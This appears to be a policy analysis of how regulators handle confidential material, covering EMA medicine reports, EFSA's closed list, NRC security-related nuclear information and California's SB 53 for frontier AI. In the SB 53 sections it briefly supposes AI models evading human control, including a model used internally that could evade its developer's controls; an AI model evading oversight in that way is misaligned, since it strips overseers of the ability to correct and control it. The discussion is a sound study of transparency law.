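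The companies also failed to show that the passages EMA planned to release would harm them. The Court held that a company must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in enough detail for judges to see how disclosure would probably damage its commercial interests. An unsupported claim that somebody might misuse the data is not enough. The company must also give EMA this explanation before the agency decides, because judges assess the decision on the information EMA had at the time. PTC had not done so, and the companies' later witness statements came too late to count. PTC had instead claimed that the whole report was confidential. That claim failed, and by relying on it PTC lost its best chance to protect particular parts of the report.

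The companies also argued that publication would interfere with EMA's decisions on future generic versions of their medicines. The Court answered that those would be separate decisions, and that the procedure for the original medicines had already closed. This timing could matter for AI model reports held by the Commission, because a regulator that supervises a model continuously may have no obvious point when its procedure closes.

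The litigation ended almost four and a half years after the original request for PTC's report. In July 2016, the President of the General Court had suspended EMA's decision to release the report while the case went on. A heading-by-heading guide may help an agency decide faster, but a company with enough at stake can still contest the decision for years.

### The closed list for food

Food law sets a firmer limit on what companies can claim as confidential. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which has applied since March 2021, EFSA publishes the studies and other information supporting an application, except where it accepts a confidentiality claim. It publishes the non-confidential version once the application is valid, so outsiders can point to missing evidence before EFSA completes its assessment. EMA's guide, by contrast, applies only after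 a procedure has finished.

The Regulation names four kinds of information that EFSA may keep confidential in any application.

| Item | Does it lose protection if relevant to the safety assessment? |
|---|---|
| The production process, including its method, innovative aspects and technical specifications | Yes |
| Commercial links between a producer or importer and the applicant or authorisation holder | No such exception |
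| Commercial information that reveals sourcing, market shares or business strategy | No such exception |
| The quantitative composition of the product | Yes |

EFSA calls this a "closed positive list". According to its practical arrangements, seven other EU laws, including those on pesticides and food additives, add items for their own sectors. Applicants seeking approval for genetically modified organisms, for example, can request confidentiality for DNA sequences, except those that inspectors use for detection. Publication is the default, so proving that disclosure would hurt a company is not enough to protect an item outside the list. EMA's annex instead gives examples of confidential information, and companies can argue for others.

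Suppose a company wants to sell a protein powder made from a fungus and asks EFSA to keep its heating temperature secret. The temperature is on the list because it is part of the production process. EFSA must then decide whether it is relevant to the safety assessment. If the heating destroys a toxin that the fungus can produce, EFSA publishes the temperature. If the heating only improves the texture, the company can still claim confidentiality.

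To keep the temperature confidential, the company would have to submit a complete version of the application, a public version without the temperature, and a "verifiable justification" for removing it. It has to demonstrate that disclosure could significantly harm its interests, perhaps by showing that competitors do not know the temperature and that finding it took expensive trials. EFSA examines the claim individually. Before refusing a claim, EFSA must tell the company why and allow two weeks for it to comment or withdraw the application. EFSA normally decides within ten weeks, and the company can ask it to reconsider before publication or go to court.

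EFSA may later have to publish information it has accepted as confidential. Before issuing its scientific opinion, it must check whether the conclusions contain confidential information about foreseeable effects on health or the environment, and publish any it finds. If EFSA's experts discovered during the assessment that the heating also removed an allergen, and relied on the temperature in their conclusions, the temperature would become public. EFSA may also disclose confidential items when urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment. EPA's greenhouse gas scheme has no comparable trigger for reviewing confidentiality.

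The phrase "relevant to the assessment of safety" is difficult to apply. Companies submit most of a food dossier because EFSA needs it to assess safety, so a broad reading would leave the production process and the composition with almost no protection. A narrow reading might cover only facts that change the conclusion, and EFSA may not know which those are until it has finished the assessment. EPA had a similar problem with the inputs to its emission equations. The problem would be worse for a safety case, because a developer includes every part of it to support a claim about safety. Drafters of an AI scheme would need a more precise test, such as whether a reader needs the passage to check a stated conclusion.

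Industry and its critics both disliked the Commission's original proposal. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, objected that a company could never verify the harm from disclosure while the information was still secret. It feared that the test might rule out confidentiality altogether, and complained that companies could not ask for an internal review of a refusal. The legislators partly met these objections by requiring proof of potential harm and allowing a company to ask EFSA to reconsider. A paper published by Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, argued that the proposal would make food applications less open, because its special rules would partly replace the general right of access to documents. The final Regulation keeps that right in force alongside the list.

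EFSA accepts confidentiality claims only for items on the list, as *Confidentiality and sanitisation* explains, and requires published material to be searchable and downloadable. It also lets people other than applicants request confidentiality, including anyone who gave data to another EU body, a national authority or a foreign government that then passed the data to EFSA (EFSA, 2023). Without that provision, a company could lose its protection because one authority shared a file with another. These procedures do not show how strictly EFSA interprets the list. That would require a count of the claims it accepts and refuses for each item, particularly those where it had to decide whether a fact was relevant to safety.

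### Whether publication helps competitors

PTC argued that rivals could benefit from its investment in research without paying for it. The worry was plausible, since another drug company had requested PTC's trial report. But a rival might use a published study in several ways, and the agencies can answer the worry better for some uses than for others.

A rival could try to use another company's trial to obtain its own authorisation. EMA's answer was data exclusivity, a period during which EU law protects the original company's data against such use. Under the food Regulation, publication likewise gives nobody permission to use the data in breach of exclusivity or intellectual property rights, and people who access the data must accept this. EMA's answer is convincing within the EU because a regulator can enforce exclusivity by refusing the rival's application.

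A rival could still submit the published report to a regulator in a country that gives such data less protection. EMA pointed to the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which obliges member countries to protect the data from unfair commercial use, but EMA cannot make another government comply. The Court of Justice left open the possibility of this kind of misuse but said that a company has to establish the risk. A company that could name the country, the likely rival and the useful passages would have a much stronger claim than PTC did.

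Data exclusivity also doesn't stop a rival from learning from disclosed results, for example by avoiding a dose that failed. EMA limits this by withholding detailed methods and plans for future products, but otherwise accepts that competitors will read the results. PTC itself acknowledged that medicines law aims to avoid duplicated research. When the results show that a treatment harmed people, a rival that reads them may benefit commercially and also spare participants in its next trial the same harm.

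PTC also argued that publication would discourage companies from giving regulators full and frank information. Janssen's advice suggests that companies write differently when they expect publication, but it concerned commercial secrets and is not evidence that anyone withheld safety results. Applicants have a strong reason to be thorough, because EMA can refuse a medicine if the evidence is inadequate. A regulator that receives AI safety documents but cannot refuse a model would have less of this leverage.

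AI developers have no equivalent of data exclusivity. If a regulator published a developer's evaluation methods, a rival could immediately use them for its own model. The developer would lose some of its advantage, but the rival's model might become safer, so a regulator has less reason to prevent the copying of evaluation methods than of training methods.

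## Nuclear plants: categories withheld for security

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withholds some documents to protect the public rather than the plant owner's business. Publishing a plan of the doors and stairways around a reactor could endanger everyone who lives nearby, whereas a drug company that publishes its own manufacturing method harms mainly itself. After September 2001, the NRC sorted the contents of plants' safety documents by subject and kept much of the safety argument public. But it also withheld two kinds of document by default, without reading them first, and took more than ten years to reverse that decision.

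### Three layers of unclassified information

The government classifies some nuclear information, such as details of uranium enrichment technology. Most documents about power stations are unclassified, but the NRC protects parts of them in three ways.

The NRC handles proprietary information, the nuclear version of confidential business information, under regulation 10 CFR 2.390. According to the copy in LegalFix's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, final NRC records are public unless the agency finds a "compelling reason" to withhold them, after weighing the interests of whoever wants secrecy against the public interest. A company that wants secrecy normally has to supply an affidavit.

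Safeguards Information is protected under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of a plant's detailed security measures and the location of certain vital equipment. The NRC must specify in regulations or orders what the category covers, and must apply the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public. The regulations in force in 2004 listed items such as patrol schedules, alarm layouts, lock combinations, and the size and response times of the guard force. Staff have no discretion to release this material, and anyone who discloses it without authority risks criminal or civil penalties. The watchdog group POGO (2005) opposed an NRC proposal to widen the category. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Nuclear Commission Re-proposes Secrecy Rule*, a later draft appeared to narrow some provisions but significantly expanded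 the definition.

The NRC calls the third layer sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information. It includes commercial secrets, personal data and anything else that could foreseeably harm the public interest. The security-related part mostly concerns how a plant is built and run rather than how guards protect it. The NRC also withholds this part under 10 CFR 2.390, but doesn't require an affidavit. Not requiring one makes sense because a company can give evidence about its competitors but knows little about who might attack it.

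| Layer | Example | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary information | A designer's commercially valuable method | NRC staff and people with whom the company shares it |
| Safeguards Information | The number of guards at a plant | People who need to know it, under controls similar to those for classified information |
| Security-related sensitive information | The room that contains a particular safety pump | Trustworthy people who need it for safe operation, and sometimes parties to a licensing hearing under a protective order |

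The third layer has the weakest legal basis because no statute names it, so the NRC needs a FOIA exemption for each document it refuses to release. *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (Cyr and Reyes, 2005) relied heavily on Exemption 4 for documents that came from plant owners, arguing that disclosure could undermine the NRC's security programmes. Since *Argus Leader*, the NRC would probably have to show that the owner keeps the information private. Most owners presumably keep their layout drawings private, but it is odd for protection against sabotage to depend on a company's habits. A careless owner could weaken the case for withholding a drawing that is just as dangerous as anyone else's.

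### From removing documents to sorting them

Before September 2001, the NRC automatically posted much of its information to a public online system without consistently checking it for sensitive material. Shortly after the attacks, it shut the system down and removed documents that might help terrorists, and it did both again on 25 October 2004. Congress did not add to the FOIA exemptions during this period, so the NRC had more freedom in choosing what to post than in refusing requests.

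When staff screened documents for the online system, they judged each one as a whole and kept it off the system if they found anything sensitive in it. If someone requested the same document under FOIA, however, staff had to review it line by line and release whatever was not exempt. A person who requested a document missing from the website might therefore receive almost all of it.

The NRC's standard for withholding also became broader. Its *Criteria to Be Used When Deciding Whether to Withhold Information* covered plant-specific information that would "clearly aid" someone planning an assault. A general standard from April 2002 required a clear and significant benefit to a terrorist. In May 2004 the commissioners told staff to withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to a terrorist, which, read literally, would include much of the material in engineering textbooks.

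Staff set out how to apply the new standard in SECY-04-0191, *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004). Officials had to consider what kind of attack the information might assist and how much radioactive material the attack could release. They also had to consider how the information related to the plant's security, whether it was available elsewhere, and whether others who held it would keep it secret. Evacuation routes, for example, stayed public because people living near a plant need to know them.

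Staff considered the purpose of an analysis as well as its subject. They would release an analysis of whether a building could withstand the strongest wind it was designed for, but withhold an analysis of how an explosive charge would bring it down. Both concern the strength of the same walls, but an engineer doing the wind analysis makes cautious assumptions and doesn't normally work out how the walls would actually fail.

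Reyes described secrecy as a hurdle whose effectiveness depends on how much the attacker already knows. He suggested that it might sometimes be better to improve a plant's security on the assumption that the information is public. He also warned that strict controls could make plants less safe if staff shared less information with one another.

The commissioners approved the paper on 9 November 2004 and called for routine updates to its examples (Vietti-Cook, 2004, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, last reviewed in January 2023, treats the paper as current guidance and says the NRC revises the table of examples periodically. The NRC can therefore change how it treats a kind of drawing without amending a regulation.

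### One safety analysis report, part by part

A plant's final safety analysis report describes the plant's design and how it would cope with accidents. Like a European medicines dossier, the report follows a standard format, so the NRC could decide in advance which sections to withhold. The table below shows how the 2004 guidance applies to a typical report.

| Part of the report | Usually public | Usually withheld |
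|---|---|---|
| General description | Low-resolution site plans and anything visible from outside | Locations of equipment, doorways and stairways |
| Site | Population, weather and earthquake data | Design of nearby dams and data on pipelines |
| Structures | Analyses of natural hazards | Information on actual structural failures that could help an attacker |
| Reactor and cooling system | The whole subject | No exception listed |
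| Emergency safety systems | Design, maintenance and normal operation | Detailed layouts |
| Accident analysis | The plant's response to the accidents it was designed for | No exception listed |
| Security | Very little | Security programmes and inspections |

Most of the withheld material shows where equipment is or how someone might sabotage it. Withholding it works well for the nuclear industry because safety arguments seldom depend on these details, so an outside engineer can still read the accident analysis and dispute its assumptions. This approach would work less well for a document in which the evidence for safety also shows how to carry out an attack.

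When the NRC withholds a figure, readers can often see that something is missing. In one NRC file, three consecutive figures each have a page showing only the figure number and a notice that the content is security-related.

The NRC had earlier tried removing more information. After 2001 it took some details out of safety analysis reports, then restored the reports without creating separate public and secret versions. It did this partly to avoid disrupting other regulatory work, such as the evaluations plant owners carry out before changing their equipment. Having owners work from one version while the public read another could easily have caused confusion.

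The NRC withholds some categories of information only temporarily. If an important piece of safety equipment is out of service, the NRC delays releasing that fact until it no longer reflects the plant's condition. Under the 2004 rules on Safeguards Information, the NRC could disclose a security weakness once the owner had corrected it, and the schedule of a series of spent fuel shipments ten days after the last one. These are effective triggers for reviewing secrecy because they depend on when the danger passes. Their drawback is that the public learns about a weakness too late to press for a repair.

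### Fire and emergency documents

The 2004 table treated fire protection and emergency planning differently from other subjects. The NRC acknowledged that most of this information would not be sensitive, but it told staff to mark incoming documents as non-public by default and review them only if someone asked.

David Lochbaum, who directed nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, learned of the practice in July 2014. He and other campaigners asked the NRC's chairman to end it (Lochbaum 2014, *Restoring public access to fire protection and emergency planning documents*). The group's *Senseless Deprivation* says that the plant owners had not asked the NRC to withhold the hundreds of fire protection documents, and that no NRC review had found anything sensitive in them.

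In a briefing for two commissioners in March 2015, which the NRC later released, Lochbaum pointed out that many of the withheld documents were requests to change a plant's licence. Members of the public have a right to contest such requests but could not see what the owner was asking for. He also found that the NRC had published the safety analysis reports for some plants in full, including Beaver Valley's second reactor, but withheld Diablo Canyon's entirely. He accepted that the NRC should withhold information that met its criteria, and complained only that it was withholding documents that didn't.

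NRC staff largely agreed. In *Reviewing Documents for Public Release Using Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information Guidance*, Satorius (2015) estimated that the agency had received or produced nearly 1,500 fire and emergency documents in 2014 without reviewing them for release. He proposed reviewing them like other documents. He expected this to add little work for fire protection documents, because plant owners already marked sensitive passages, but he was less sure about emergency plans and safety analysis reports. The commissioners unanimously approved the change in June 2015. That December, the agency published a notice to plant owners on submitting all three kinds of document, according to NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries*.

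The new policy was not retroactive, so anyone who wanted an older document still had to make a FOIA request. If a new document contained any sensitive passage, the NRC would keep the whole document off the website unless someone requested it or the NRC needed to disclose it in a formal proceeding. The NRC planned separate guidance so that it could publish the non-sensitive parts of safety analysis reports.

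*NRC Restores Public Access to Information* (Lochbaum, 2015) fairly explains why the NRC began withholding documents by default. In 2004, people disagreed about what counted as sensitive information and plant owners had no process for marking it, so the agency chose to be cautious. It adopted a general policy on sensitive information in October 2005, which removed much of the original reason for the default. But the default lasted almost another decade because nobody was required to review it.

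### Published safety documents in Britain

In Britain, the nuclear and environmental regulators can assess a reactor design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. During this Generic Design Assessment, the designer publishes its safety documents with sensitive material removed and invites public comments. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 protect what British law calls Sensitive Nuclear Information. Export controls restrict some technical details, and the designer can also withhold commercial secrets.

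GE Vernova's published documents on a reactor developed with Hitachi show how a designer applies these rules. A notice in one document states that it contains no Sensitive Nuclear Information and nothing subject to British or American export controls. Its pages are labelled "Non-Proprietary Information" for the United States and "Not Protectively Marked" for Britain. The designer has therefore checked commercial confidentiality, security and export control separately, which is more informative than a single label clearing the document for publication.

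Even the security argument is partly public. In another document in the set, GE Vernova includes tables of its security claims and of "forward actions", the work still to do. The NRC, by contrast, treats a site's physical security plan as Safeguards Information. This comparison makes Britain look somewhat more open than it is, because a generic design has no guards or patrols to describe yet. Also, if the designer writes a clean public version instead of blanking out passages, readers can't tell how much is missing.

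### The dam above Oconee

The most serious criticism of the NRC's labels concerns Oconee, a three-reactor station in South Carolina, downstream from the Jocassee Dam. In June 2010 the NRC sent its owner, Duke Energy, a letter confirming measures to protect the reactors from flooding if the dam failed. Luis Reyes, who had signed the 2004 guidance and was by then a regional administrator, signed the letter. In April 2011, five weeks after flooding led to the meltdowns at Fukushima, NRC staff discussed Oconee's performance at a public meeting. They covered two other findings from 2010 but, according to Lochbaum's briefing, did not mention the letter.

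The guidance was hard to apply to dams. Staff were to publish information about natural hazards, but they could withhold the design of nearby dams and were to follow other agencies' rules on dam information. A flood or an attack can make a dam fail, and the water reaches the reactors either way, so the distinction between the wind analysis and the explosives analysis doesn't apply to dams. Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, marked up the guidance and found passages supporting both disclosure and secrecy. In an email in the NRC's files, he judged that in 2007 the balance had favoured withholding the information.

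Criscione nevertheless supported a complaint by his colleague Richard Perkins, who was lead author on an NRC study of dam failures. Truthout reported that Perkins wrote to the agency's Inspector General in September 2012, alleging that the NRC had "intentionally mischaracterized" safety information as security information to conceal it. When an NRC reviewer disputed internally whether the flood analysis assumed high enough reservoir levels, that document was also given a security label, marking it for official use only.

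The NRC's spokesman would not comment on the complaint but told HuffPost that the agency had coordinated the necessary redactions with the Department of Homeland Security, the federal energy regulator and the Army Corps of Engineers (*Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?* says that Homeland Security found nothing in the study that needed redaction. Both accounts could be true if another agency asked for the cuts, or if the NRC consulted Homeland Security and then withheld more than the department recommended.

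The Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, reported in *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) that an NRC investigation found 19 stations had failed to protect against flooding. The NRC assured the office that, after several detailed assessments, it considered Oconee's current flood barrier adequate, but Criscione still disagreed.

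This does not prove that officials used the security label to hide a safety problem. They had a plausible reason to use it, since a court had allowed another agency to withhold maps of the flooding that would follow a breach of the Hoover or Glen Canyon dams. But withholding information about a hazard until someone fixes it leaves the plant's neighbours least informed when they are most at risk. The NRC could have disclosed that the reactors needed better flood protection and when the work was due, and still withheld the details of how the dam might fail.

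The agency has sometimes moved towards this kind of partial disclosure. In April 2006 it approved releasing more security-related information from its routine oversight of plants, according to EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* (2006).

### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

Sorting by subject, like EPA's rulings on single fields, works poorly for facts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Difficult negotiations with the National Academy of Sciences over the public version of its study of spent fuel storage prompted the NRC's commissioners to ask a task force in March 2005 to examine this problem. The task force also concluded that, before work begins, the NRC should agree with outside researchers on who controls publication.

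Cyr and Reyes, who submitted the task force's report, describe a legal doctrine called the mosaic or compilation theory. It lets an agency withhold information that is not exempt by itself but would reveal something protected when combined with other information. In one case, a court let the customs service withhold figures for sales between a parent company and its subsidiary. A competitor could have combined the figures with other available data to work out what the goods cost to make. In another case, seaport inspection data combined with known facts could have helped smugglers avoid inspection.

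Under the task force's guidance, staff may apply the theory even when the pieces are in different documents, and they don't need conclusive proof of harm. But they may not use it to withhold exactly what the NRC has already released, or information that is easy to find online. They may use it for facts that were once public but have become hard to find, such as those in obscure journals. The task force understood that agencies across the government used the theory sparingly. They have good reason to, because almost any fact might be the last one somebody needs, and an official could use that argument to withhold everything.

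The 2004 guidance handles some combinations of information by considering context. Staff can release a description of a safety system in a licensing document but withhold the same description when it appears alongside the plant's weaknesses in a study of how to attack the plant. The rule on current conditions covers another combination. It is public knowledge which systems matter most in an accident, and a maintenance record may look trivial, but an attacker with both could work out that the plant is currently easier to attack.

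A harder case was the combinations of equipment failures that, together with a particular starting event, would damage a reactor's core. Reyes saw a stronger argument for withholding these than general measures of each system's importance. But they were already public, and the NRC was increasingly using such risk studies in its everyday decisions, so staff did not plan to withhold the combinations outside security work. Staff continued to withhold the detailed computer models, which someone could presumably have used to work out new combinations.

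These rules work best when the sensitive combination is inside a single document or involves a condition staff know about. They help less when the pieces arrive years apart and different officials review them. The task force warned that once the NRC has published information in one document, it will struggle to withhold the same information in another. It also said staff must still decide case by case whether particular information is exempt. Staff can quickly check a drawing against the table, but only someone who knows both the plant and the public record can judge what the drawing adds to everything already published.

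## California, New York and Illinois: confidentiality fixed by type of AI document

California's legislature itself sorted AI documents by type, whereas the NRC sorts nuclear safety documents by subject. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish some documents on their websites and send others to state officials in confidence. But developers choose what to remove from the documents they publish, and no official has to read the removed passages.

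SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

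### Five documents

The table follows the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Sections are in California's Business and Professions Code unless marked otherwise.

| Document | Author | Recipient | Public status | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | Anyone, through the developer's website | Public, with redactions allowed | 22757.12(a), (b), (f) |
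| Transparency report | Any frontier developer; large ones must add summaries of risk assessments | Anyone, through the developer's website | Public, with redactions allowed | 22757.12(c), (f) |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests | 22757.12(d); 22757.13(b), (f) |
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer or member of the public | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests | 22757.13(a), (c), (f) |
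| Employee report | Employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney General, a federal authority, or a suitable person inside the company | Exempt from requests under California's records law | Labor Code 1107.1; 22757.13(f) |

In its framework, a large developer explains its general approach to ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Frontier developers also release a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

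The full evaluation report is not on the list. Suppose a large developer tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks. If it releases the model, it must publish a summary of the test and the results. If it uses the model only within the company, it sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which the public does not see. It keeps the full report in both cases. Whether the summary is public therefore depends on who uses the model, which is easy to establish but is a poor guide to whether the findings would help an attacker. Outsiders can read in the framework how the developer assesses internal use, but not what it found.

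SB 53 does not require safety cases either, although the state's expert working group argued in June 2025 that transparency about them shows how developers justify their decisions. A developer can include a safety case in its transparency report, but the law requires only summaries. California therefore avoids most of the sorting that EMA has to do with medicines dossiers, because the sensitive detail never reaches a public or government file. As a result, however, neither officials nor the public can follow the developer's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

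### The redaction rule

A developer may redact a framework or transparency report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The commercial ground covers only trade secrets, so it is narrower than Exemption 4. The public safety ground is unusual because the company, rather than a regulator such as the NRC, judges what might help an attacker.

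The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. For example, it might say that it removed the names of three software tools because attackers could use them to find weaknesses in its systems. Readers would then know what kind of information was missing and whether it affected the argument. The qualification is sensible because a detailed description can give away the secret, but a developer could also use the qualification to justify a description too vague for anyone to tell whether the redaction was necessary.

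The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves evidence for an investigation, but may delete it after that. SB 53 does not require the developer to review its redactions or to restore a passage once the danger has passed. The yearly review of the framework would be a convenient time to reconsider old redactions.

### Who can check a redaction

No official approves redactions under SB 53 or routinely receives the unredacted text, whereas EMA does both. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text but gives no one an express right to request it.

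The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework with unnecessary redactions arguably would not comply, and the Attorney General could seek the original as evidence. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a redaction that reverses the apparent meaning of a passage. But officials would first need a reason to suspect a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

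Nobody else can bring such a case, and SB 53 gives newspapers no equivalent of the FOIA suit that the *Washington Post* brought over Tesla's crash reports. The penalty provision also covers only large developers, so a smaller one may redact under the same rule without facing that penalty if it removes too much.

This leaves employees as the most likely source of evidence, because some of them will have read the original. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee with reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law is protected from retaliation for reporting it to the authorities. "Covered employees", a narrower group who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected if they report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. Contractors and outside evaluators have neither protection, although companies often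 hire them to test models. An evaluator who saw that a developer had redacted an embarrassing result as a trade secret would therefore take a considerable risk by reporting the redaction.

### The exemption from the Public Records Act

A request under the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA, led to the court case over Waymo's permit application. SB 53 avoids such disputes over incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and covered employees' reports by exempting all three from the Act entirely. An official only has to confirm that a document is one of these types.

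The exemption is quick to apply but covers harmless facts along with dangerous ones. An incident report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use. The date and the answer about internal use would seldom help an attacker, and the legislature could have made those two fields public.

California's constitution requires any law that limits public access to official records to include findings that explain why. The legislature found that the exempt reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The finding does not mention trade secrets. It supports withholding dangerous passages and perhaps whole reports while an emergency continues. It offers weaker support for keeping a report secret years after the developer has fixed the problem, yet the exemption has no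 end date.

The wording also leaves some related documents outside the exemption. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, so other rules would determine whether a notice sent only to the police is confidential. Other rules would also apply to a report from an employee who is not "covered". An older law requires the Attorney General to keep information from the state's whistleblower hotline confidential during the initial review. SB 53 would not exempt a full evaluation report that a developer volunteered to the state just because it concerned safety. Unlisted documents therefore fall under the ordinary Public Records Act by default, and officials may have to rule on them case by case.

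According to Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This permission does not cover summaries of internal-use risk, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. A legislator investigating an incident might therefore receive the incident report but not the developer's earlier assessment of the same model.

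If California shared an incident report with a federal agency, the agency would handle requests for it under FOIA and would not be bound by the state exemption. The Office of Emergency Services could also use its power to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's. That rule would not have to require reports to the state, so California might never receive the reports its own law makes confidential.

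From 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. According to CalMatters (2025), readers will not learn which models were involved. That may be hard to ensure with so few companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. Even with several more developers, incidents of a particular type would rarely meet EPA's requirement that a published total include data from at least four unrelated contributors. The office may have to leave out useful details or accept that readers will guess the company.

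### How assessments of internal use became confidential

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a version of the bill that would have required large developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule they set themselves. Developers could have redacted the assessments on the same grounds that later became law, but would have had to explain the redactions.

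That version would also have required developers to publish more detail about released models, namely the results of risk assessments, including those by outside contractors, and any limits the developers placed on what those contractors could disclose. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for going ahead, which was the closest the bill came to requiring a public safety case.

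By 11 September, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection produced a second analysis, the bill no longer required developers to publish assessments of internal use. Instead, they would send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. For released models, the bill now required summaries of the assessments and their results. The committee attributed the bill's overall narrowing to opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

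The committee valued the new summaries because the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release. A transparency report would come too late to reveal that a developer's own staff were using a model that could evade their controls. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported SB 53, including its requirement for confidential summaries. It thought that without the bill, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

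The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They considered quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state. They also argued for excluding trade secrets and security information from disclosure altogether rather than making companies justify redactions.

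The risk of theft is a serious objection, because an office holding summaries from every large developer would be an attractive target. That is a reason to require strong security and brief submissions. The trade groups' other evidence was weaker. They cited the working group's advice to disclose concrete vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who could fix them. In the same passage, the working group accepted that general details about risks can be public. Its advice gives little reason to object to a confidential summary, and would have supported publishing general findings while withholding the method of attack.

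Excluding information altogether, as they preferred, would also have left readers with less to question, because a developer would not have had to mention what it left out. The adopted law partly has this effect, because companies can omit a great deal from summaries without redacting anything.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect before its reporting arrangements were complete. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advised company lawyers to use the interim contact details on the website of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which had not yet released its official system. The office later opened a secure portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes it as a place to confidentially submit incident reports and periodic summaries of internal-use risk. Members of the public can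 also use it to report incidents.

The portal protects information in transit but does not give the office the expertise to assess it. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the working group's report, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. If a confidential summary reveals a serious risk, officials therefore cannot discuss it publicly and may be unable to order the company to reduce it.

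Redactions in published frameworks are easier for outsiders to examine, because each should come with an explanation. Researchers could compare how often companies use each ground and how specific their explanations are. But a company that redacts little is not necessarily open. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a flexible set of requirements that companies can fill in as best practice develops. A company can therefore write a general framework with nothing to redact, while one that describes its methods fully may have to remove several passages.

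*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the level of detail as one of the main choices for California. The report, a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, was published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November 2026. Under the approach it describes, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. It also calls for a stronger system of evaluation and for developers to report enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, and so now work on both sides of the reporting duty.

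The redaction rule fits the "trust" half of this approach better than the "verify" half, because officials cannot verify a claim that relies on a redacted result they cannot see. The legislature could correct this without requiring developers to publish more, by letting the Office of Emergency Services inspect unredacted frameworks and transparency reports on the developer's premises. This would also partly address the trade groups' worry about theft, since the state would not need to keep copies.

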